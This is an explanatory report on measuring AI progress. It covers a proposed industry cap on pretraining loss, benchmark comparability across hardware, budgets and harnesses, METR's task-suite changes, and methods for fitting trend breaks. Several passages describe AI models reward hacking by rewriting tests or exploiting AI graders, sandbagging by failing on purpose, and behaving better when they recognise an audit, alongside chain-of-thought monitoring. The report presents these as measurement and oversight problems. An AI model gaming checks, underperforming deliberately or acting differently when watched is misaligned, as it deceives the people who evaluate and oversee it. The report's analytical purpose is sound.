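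Pachocki also names four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses. One is that losses from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look misleadingly close to any fixed limit, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test text.

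Connecting loss to particular abilities is harder. A security team can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove 39% of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.65, but only 7% if it were 0.30. Even if the minimum were known, equal reductions in loss would not necessarily mean equal gains in ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in proportion to it.

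Pachocki's remaining difficulty is that loss misses any progress made after pretraining. Anthropic's reply concentrated on this one.

### What loss misses

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

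Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was still 0.279 in February 2025, then reached 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model that November. These values are numerically much lower than OpenAI's, but each company used its own text and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Both are fairly flat for a long time and steeper in 2026.

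Kaplan compared these losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI values aren't directly comparable with the public index, but they put both companies' models on one scale.

| Model | Text used for loss | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's | 0.279 | 132.9 |
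| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI's | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored more than ten points above the first. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

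Reinforcement learning explains much of the gap. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem step by step before answering, which greatly improved their results in subjects like maths and programming. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a stronger base model but no comparable training in reasoning. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound but no upper bound on what a model can do.

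Loss tracks ability more closely when the models come from one developer within a few months. Across Anthropic's three internal models from August, September and November 2026, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225, while AECI rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. Opus 5.5 was an exception even within this short period, with a higher loss (0.243) than the August model but also a higher AECI (177.4).

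Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's public ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The sample is small, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

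### The proposed limits

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. The unreleased November model was at 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 about four months after it. This projection explains the urgency, though it only extends a short trend in a straight line.

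Pachocki also expects oversight to get harder. Developers currently watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. As base models improve, this text may become less informative, and models may more often detect that they are being tested.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. No developer would cross the limit until the milestone was reached, and the industry would then set the next limit. Several OpenAI employees stressed that this was not yet a specific plan. Pachocki doesn't say who would adjudicate. The expected window of 0.68 to 0.70 is not a proposed limit.

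The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers would either stop indefinitely or face pressure to accept a weak milestone.

### Making a model look worse

A company that reports loss to show progress wants it to be low, but under a limit it would want a high loss, which is easy to produce. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

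An auditor would notice that trick. Kaplan gives subtler examples, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the test text be formatted differently from the training text. Each could raise the measured loss without making the model any worse after RL. Some of these changes might also have legitimate purposes, so if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, the auditor may not be able to tell whether it is cheating.

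Kaplan adds that inflating the loss costs a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases by reading the training code and using extra training to try to bring out hidden abilities. They see the limit as a first standard that the industry could keep amending. But binding limits would make loss over time a less reliable measure of progress, because if it stayed flat, developers could have either stopped making progress or learned to hide it.

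### More reinforcement learning

Under a limit on loss, developers could still improve their models with RL. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, the limit would cut the pace of progress by at most half, and by less if they moved staff and computing power from pretraining to RL. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

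Kaplan worries that the shift would also make models less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task properly. Companies under a cap might apply very intensive RL to small, cheap base models. They could even include ordinary next-token prediction in the RL stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

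As evidence, Kaplan compared four models that went through later training at the same time. An automated audit scored each model for misalignment, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit.

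Stronger base models also bring the opposite risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but argues that monitor models will improve too. Four scores from one company's audit are too little evidence to show which risk is greater.

### Progress held in reserve

Companies could keep looking for better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and use them all as soon as it was lifted. If they paused for a year and research continued at its 2026 pace, the next model's loss could drop by 0.156 at once, more than the whole fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Research would probably slow somewhat without large new models to test ideas on, but the jump could still be bigger than any between past generations. A competitor that stole the unused methods, or a company that broke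 the agreement, could make the same jump.

Larsen and colleagues take this problem seriously but still favour the limit. They argue that nearly every way of slowing AI stores up some potential for later. If companies move computing power from capabilities research to safety, for example, they can move it back. A delay does harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and the industry could raise the limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump. Because RL would continue, a cap on loss would also store up less progress than a cap on general capability, though it would slow AI less for the same reason.

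They conclude that the proposal would be good as it stands if a reasonable third party enforced it, though some alternatives would be better. The uncertain floor and the weak link to specific abilities don't trouble them much, because those problems mainly affect when to slow down, and they think the time has already come. They see the omission of RL as a reason to add further limits later. They would support the plan more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available for AI research or delay the use of new models.

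Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index measured after RL, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. The index would have correctly placed o3 above GPT-4.5, but it depends on benchmarks that saturate, and a company can calculate it only after finishing the model. By then, the company could already be using the model to build the next one. Kaplan therefore also points to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

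## Keeping scores comparable across hardware, budgets and test environments

A higher score is evidence of a better model only if nothing else changed between the two tests, and often something did. The newer model may have run on faster hardware, used more computation per answer, had better supporting software or faced different tasks. Any of these changes can distort a trend, and when one coincides with a new model, its effect is easy to mistake for progress.

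Testers need to record the exact version of a model and the form in which it ran. METR first estimated the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, labelled 0314 and 1106, at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so a point marked only "GPT-4" could refer to either. Operators can also alter a model to run it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting an open-source model with 176 billion parameters onto small machines by removing some of its specialised parts and storing others in a three-bit format. The compressed model won't always give the same answers as the original.

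### Hardware and time limits

Hardware hardly affects the score when there is no time limit, because a slow chip performs the same calculations as a fast one and only finishes later. With a deadline, a faster chip lets the model try more ideas.

Frieder built the compressed system for ARC Prize 2026, a competition whose entries ran offline with limited hardware and time. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four L4 graphics chips, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000. Limits like these make entries comparable, but they also make scores depend on engineering that has little to do with intelligence. Compression made room for a larger model, and a small helper model that predicted the next few tokens made it run faster. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

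*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Better models, better methods of using them and more efficient software could all have contributed, and the two scores alone don't show how much each did.

No machine can serve as the standard forever, since many current models would not fit on hardware from 2019. Testers could instead use hardware typical of each year, but the trend would then reflect better chips as well as better models. That is fine for measuring what AI can do by a deadline, but misleading as a measure of whether the models themselves have improved.

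Reporting the time next to the score avoids some of the difficulty. Using simulated response times, OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The gap of about seven points would probably be much wider with a limit of 45 minutes per task, because Sol would often run out of time.

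### Four ways to set the budget

Current models can use more computing on a question by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. A tester comparing generations of models therefore has to decide what to hold equal, and that choice changes what the comparison measures.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What could raise the score of an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | What can the system finish before a deadline? | Faster chips or more efficient software |
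| Computation | Which system gets more out of the same number of calculations? | Better prompts or tools |
| Money | What can a customer get for a given price? | Price cuts, including subsidised ones |
| Nothing (best achievable performance) | What could the system do with generous support? | Larger budgets or more persistent testers |

Holding computation equal comes closest of these to testing whether methods have improved, but outsiders can rarely do this with closed models because they don't know how many calculations went into an answer. Counting tokens is a poor substitute because a large model performs far more calculations per token than a small one.

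For safety, the best achievable score is usually the relevant one, because a determined attacker won't stop at the tester's budget. It is also the hardest to measure. No experiment can prove that another prompt or another thousand dollars would not have raised the result, so every published figure is a lower bound. If testers also try harder each year, the trend in scores will partly reflect their extra effort.

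The choice can even determine which company appears to lead. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that on most of the graphs OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, its models and Anthropic's had similar maximum scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score at a much lower price. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI selected those graphs. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum effort setting, but at a lower setting the top models tied at 62.

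Testers cannot rely on a model's effort setting to control the cost of a test, because a lower setting can cost more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard software at several effort settings. Medium effort scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, while maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. Reasoning more about each move let the model solve games in fewer moves, which saved more money than the extra reasoning cost.

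### The falling price of a given score

Holding spending equal is hard because the price of AI changes quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates, using five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) after a year, a 13-fold fall. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) gives this rate for the period since 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that it goes back to late 2021.

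One of Roodman and Bye's examples is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75% with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This was a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, far above the average. Costs tend to fall fastest soon after models first reach a level, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

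The rate also depends on the subject. It was 16- to 19-fold a year for maths and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. An older estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score chosen, so a single figure leaves out a lot of variation.

Cheaper computing can raise the scores in a fixed-budget series even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts, each attempt costs a dollar, and software can check the answers. If the price falls 13-fold, a dollar buys 13 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹³, so the score on a one-dollar budget rises from 20% to about 95%.

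Price data can also keep a saturated test useful. When every leading model can pass 75% on GPQA Diamond, the models still differ in how much it costs to reach that score.

The benchmark price leaves out some of the costs of useful work. In the comments on Roodman and Bye's post, a reader called Mira argues that real projects also pay for retries, checking software and the person who approves the result, and expects those costs to fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, notes that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be due to a subsidy. Roodman and Bye say the figures should not be read as exact. A subsidy would especially distort a long series, because prices could rise again if the investors' money ran out, and a chart of score per dollar would then make AI appear to be getting worse.

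### Scoring how efficiently a system learns

All these budgets cover the cost of using a skill. François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC tests, proposed in 2019 that a measure of intelligence should count the cost of acquiring it. A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. Chollet's measure rewards a system for handling situations unlike those it has met, relative to what it knew at the start and the experience it needed. In outline:

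learning efficiency ≈ difficulty of the new situations handled ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. If they started with equal prior knowledge, the quicker learner scores higher. But if the quicker learner had already practised on thousands of similar games, its advantage might disappear, because the score accounts for prior knowledge. The full version of the score averages over many tasks.

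ARC-AGI-3 compares how many actions models and people take, which is only a partial measure of learning efficiency because nobody knows how to measure everything a language model has absorbed in training. Its games depend only on basic concepts that people are assumed to share. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This fits ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can.

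Action counts suit a long series because chip speeds and prices don't affect them directly. But they don't measure how much a model reasons between moves, or how much it has already practised games, which can be far more than any person has. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* helps account for the reasoning by plotting cost per task against score. Prior practice is harder to account for, and it is probably the part of Chollet's denominator that changes most from one generation of models to the next.

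### The software around the model

GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a provider adapter, software that uses a company's own features for managing a model's memory. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. These are the results that ARC Prize and Faisal give for four recent models:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
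| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The measured pace of progress and the measured gap between companies both depend on the test setup. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor. With the adapter, it scored only 0.1 points higher, because its predecessor was already close to the maximum score. Gemini 4 Argon was 20.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup and 2.5 points behind with the adapter.

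Memory accounts for much of the difference. The standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapter also preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard setup. When both setups solved a game at the same reasoning level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

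OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides discarding the model's reasoning, the official software dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost track of what it had tried. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that fixing both faults raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports that, with the fixes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

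Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the score much further without changing the model's weights. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes the software they built, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model thus scored 13%, 38% and 95% in three different setups.

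Part of the last figure comes from replaying games. Sol first played every game at a high effort setting, then replayed at maximum effort any game on which it had scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result. This rule raises the average score even if maximum effort is no better than high effort. For example, a model that is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game averages 75 with one run, but 82.5 if it replays once after scoring 60 and keeps the higher score.

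Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, offer a useful criterion for a fair setup. They separate a task from the interface through which a subject meets it. The task must be identical for everyone, but the interface should suit the subject, without adding or hiding information about the task. Their example is an exercise that can appear as a string of characters or as a picture. People would do much better with the picture, although it contains the same information.

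By this standard, the adapter seems fair, since giving a model access to its own earlier reasoning reveals nothing new about the game. Zeng and colleagues' software is harder to judge. It doesn't reveal any rules either, but it supplies a method for finding them, which is arguably part of what the test was meant to measure. ARC Prize can still defend its minimal setup as a test of how well a model copes with little support, but customers learn more about the product they will use from scores obtained with the adapter.

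### When METR replaced its testing software

Setups sometimes have to change, and METR's experience suggests how to do it. In January 2026, METR moved from Vivaria, testing software it had developed itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models in both systems on its original tasks:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
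|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in the other system, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts and tools happened to suit them. The other differences could easily be due to chance. On METR's newer set of tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizon in both systems. For example, o3's was 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other.

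Small changes can still distort a trend if they affect old and new models differently. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 31-fold in Vivaria and 45-fold in Inspect, or 5.0 and 5.5 doublings. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time would be about 10% shorter in Inspect. The estimates are far too noisy to rely on that figure, since the range for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about 21 hours. But without running the same models in both environments, nobody could have told whether the new software affected the results.

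### A new set of tasks

METR changed its tasks at the same time, and this had a larger effect. It removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. It also updated 53 tasks, revising the definition, the estimate of how long people need, or both. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

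The extra tasks made the newest estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. They also moved the estimates themselves:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
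| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models had not changed, but older ones now scored lower and newer ones higher, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the horizon's apparent yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

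Between GPT-4 (1106) and Opus 4.5, the old estimates imply 5.1 doublings and the new ones 6.5. About nine tenths of that difference comes from lowering the estimate for GPT-4, and the rest comes from raising the estimate for Opus 4.5. The new estimates also shorten the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, even though that period includes neither version of GPT-4.

The new doubling time lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns against concluding from this that the difference is only chance. The interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing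 tasks. Such a rule would let a tester add tasks without an unnoticed change in what the score measures. The choice of reference machine poses the same problem for universal intelligence.

### Models that nobody can test again

The obvious remedy is to run every old model on the new tasks, but METR did this for only 14 of its 33 models. It skipped some because they were well behind the frontier when released and would hardly affect the trend. Others were no longer available. Once a company switches off a closed model that it offers only through its own servers, outsiders can no longer test it. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

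METR therefore joined its old estimates for those three models to its new estimates for later ones. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. Both calculations use the same numbers for the earliest models, which makes the agreement less reassuring. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3.5's estimate as they lowered GPT-4's, the joined line starts too high and understates the growth.

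Planning ahead can limit the problems caused by models being retired. METR tested GPT-4 (0314) and o1-preview on the new tasks, in the old software, before the models became unavailable. Open-weight models make good permanent reference points, because anyone who keeps a copy can run it again years later. Testers can also use a retired model's saved answers to correct a scoring error on an old task, but not to find out how the model would have handled a new one.

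### Leaks, cheating and deliberate failure

Even with the same tasks and software, the score can stop reflecting ability, for instance when questions and answers leak into training data. If a model remembers a share *f* of the answers and would get a share *p* of the others right, its score is *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. A model that would score 50% without leaks gets 60% if it remembers a fifth of the answers. Leaks usually accumulate as people discuss a test online, so scores could rise steadily across successive models with identical ability.

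Private questions reduce this risk, but a gap between public and private scores is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, both with the official software. The public games may have been in its training data, or they may be easier. Mowshowitz suspects that leakage helped GPT-6.2 Astra set its record on TasteVal, a test of judgment in designing experiments.

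Models can also satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair some software might rewrite the tests so that they always pass. METR revised or removed some of its tasks because they were easy to cheat on, and others because their instructions were confusing or their scoring was wrong. Finding a loophole takes skill, so stronger models may gain more from a badly designed task than weaker ones do. If a model solves 20 of 50 tasks and exploits loopholes in another five, it scores 50% instead of 40%, while an older model that misses the loopholes gets credit only for the tasks it solves.

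Models can also exploit AI graders. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Testers can have people read a sample of the answers and publish two scores, one that counts cheating as failure and one that doesn't. If they fix a loophole, they also need to rescore the earlier models, or the new one will look worse by comparison than it is.

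A model can also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz names it as another concern with GPT-6.2 Astra. If one model solves 60% of a test, and its successor could solve 75% but deliberately fails a fifth of those tasks, both score 60% and progress seems to have stopped. Presenting the same tasks both as a test and as ordinary work could expose some sandbagging, but not if the model does it in both cases.

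Repeating the test doesn't remove these errors, because they come from the models and the tasks, not from chance. Leaks and cheating raise scores and sandbagging lowers them, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. All three could also grow as models become more capable, which would distort the measured trend.

### What to record with every score

A later researcher can correct for many of these differences, but only if the original tester wrote them down. A usable record contains:

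- the exact model version, its release date, any compression and the reasoning setting;
- the date of the test and who ran it;
- the hardware, if known, the time limit and the time actually taken;
- the tokens used, the total cost and the prices on that date;
- the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them;
- the version of the test software, with its prompts, tools and handling of memory;
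- the version of the task set, which tasks are public, and which human times are measured or estimated;
- the scoring code, the treatment of cheating and any evidence of leaks or sandbagging;
- the number of tasks and the confidence interval;
- the full answers, and the results of at least two older models under the same conditions.

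## Fitting a trend and testing whether it has changed

Once scores are comparable, researchers can estimate the rate of progress by fitting a line or curve to them. To test whether that rate has changed, they check whether a trend that bends fits better than a straight one. They have to make several choices before fitting either trend, and each can change the result.

### Models, dates and units

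Most analyses keep only the models that were at the frontier when they came out. This suits questions about the best AI available and stops small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it discards most of the data. When Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI, only 17 of its 149 models had set a record. Another option is to use the main numbered releases from a few leading companies, whether or not they set a record.

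A researcher can also fit a trend to one developer's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when the data include every developer. The rates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

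The number of releases also affects the fitted line. A company that ships five small upgrades instead of one large one puts five points on the chart, which gives that period more influence. Turning the frontier into a daily series avoids this, but the researcher then has to choose values for the days between records. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's ECI of 162.5 since 9 June. A chart of record-setting models has no points for those 12 weeks, while a daily series that carries the best score forward counts them as 12 weeks of zero progress.

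Even the date of a model can be unclear. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) dates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to March 2022, when the original GPT-3.5 appeared, while Epoch AI's copy of METR's data dates it to September 2023. The model has a time horizon of about 36 seconds, compared with 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. It is therefore a frontier model if it came out a year before GPT-4, as the earlier date implies, but not if it came out six months after. Dating models by the end of training would exclude delays for safety testing or marketing, but outsiders rarely know when training ended.

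The last choice is whether to take logarithms. Researchers usually do for time horizons, because a constant doubling time then becomes a straight line. On a log scale, going from four minutes to eight counts as much as going from four hours to eight. Without logarithms, the newest models dominate the fit because their errors are larger in minutes. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds is an error of less than half a minute. The ECI already rises in a fairly straight line, so it needs no logarithm.

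### A line with one corner

The simplest test for a trend break fits two straight pieces that meet at a date *T*:

score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

The slope is *b* before *T* and *b* + *c* after it, so the slope ratio is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. A ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast. For a given *T*, a computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the squared errors. Researchers can have the computer try many dates and keep the one that fits best, or choose *T* themselves. Anthropic puts the break at a particular earlier model, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

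That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a company has released six models:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 27 |
| Score | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 133 |

With the break at model E, the slope is 12 points a year before and 36 after, a ratio of 3.0. With the break at model D, the best-fitting slopes are 11.5 and 18.5, a ratio of 1.6. Using the same six scores, one analyst could report that the rate of progress had tripled and another that it had risen by 60%.

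The perfect fit is weak evidence for a break at E, because only one model comes after E and the second piece can always tilt to pass through a single point. If F's true score were 130, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2. An error that large is quite possible, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI fitted a two-piece line to the ECI frontier from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last tenths of the date range. Excluding these dates keeps the result from depending on the last one or two models, but it also prevents the method from finding a very recent break.

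The best-fitting date for a change in trend was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI summarizes as a 90% acceleration. The same method found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. METR had noted a possible fall in the doubling time from seven months to four that year, which Ho and colleagues convert to a ratio of 1.75. All these estimates point to faster progress, but the size of the increase ranges from 40% to 90%.

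A two-piece line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more adjustable numbers, *c* and *T*. Epoch AI therefore compared the lines using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalize extra adjustable numbers. Lower scores are better. The straight line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and the two-piece line scored 43.6 and 47.0.

To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 frontier points, allowing repeats. The two-piece line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. Refitting the break on resampled data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but it could have been anything from a modest increase in the slope to a tripling.

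Epoch AI did not compare the two-piece line with a smooth curve. If progress had been speeding up gradually all along, a two-piece line would still have fit the data better than a straight one, and the date where the two pieces meet would have meant little.

### Eight curves and later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) filled this gap by comparing eight ways of describing progress. In the formulas, *t* is the time in years since the first observation.

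| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a change of pace or both |
| Piecewise line | One straight line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | Possibly a sudden change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A slow acceleration |
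| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | An acceleration whose strength depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | A score that goes to infinity at time *t*₀ |

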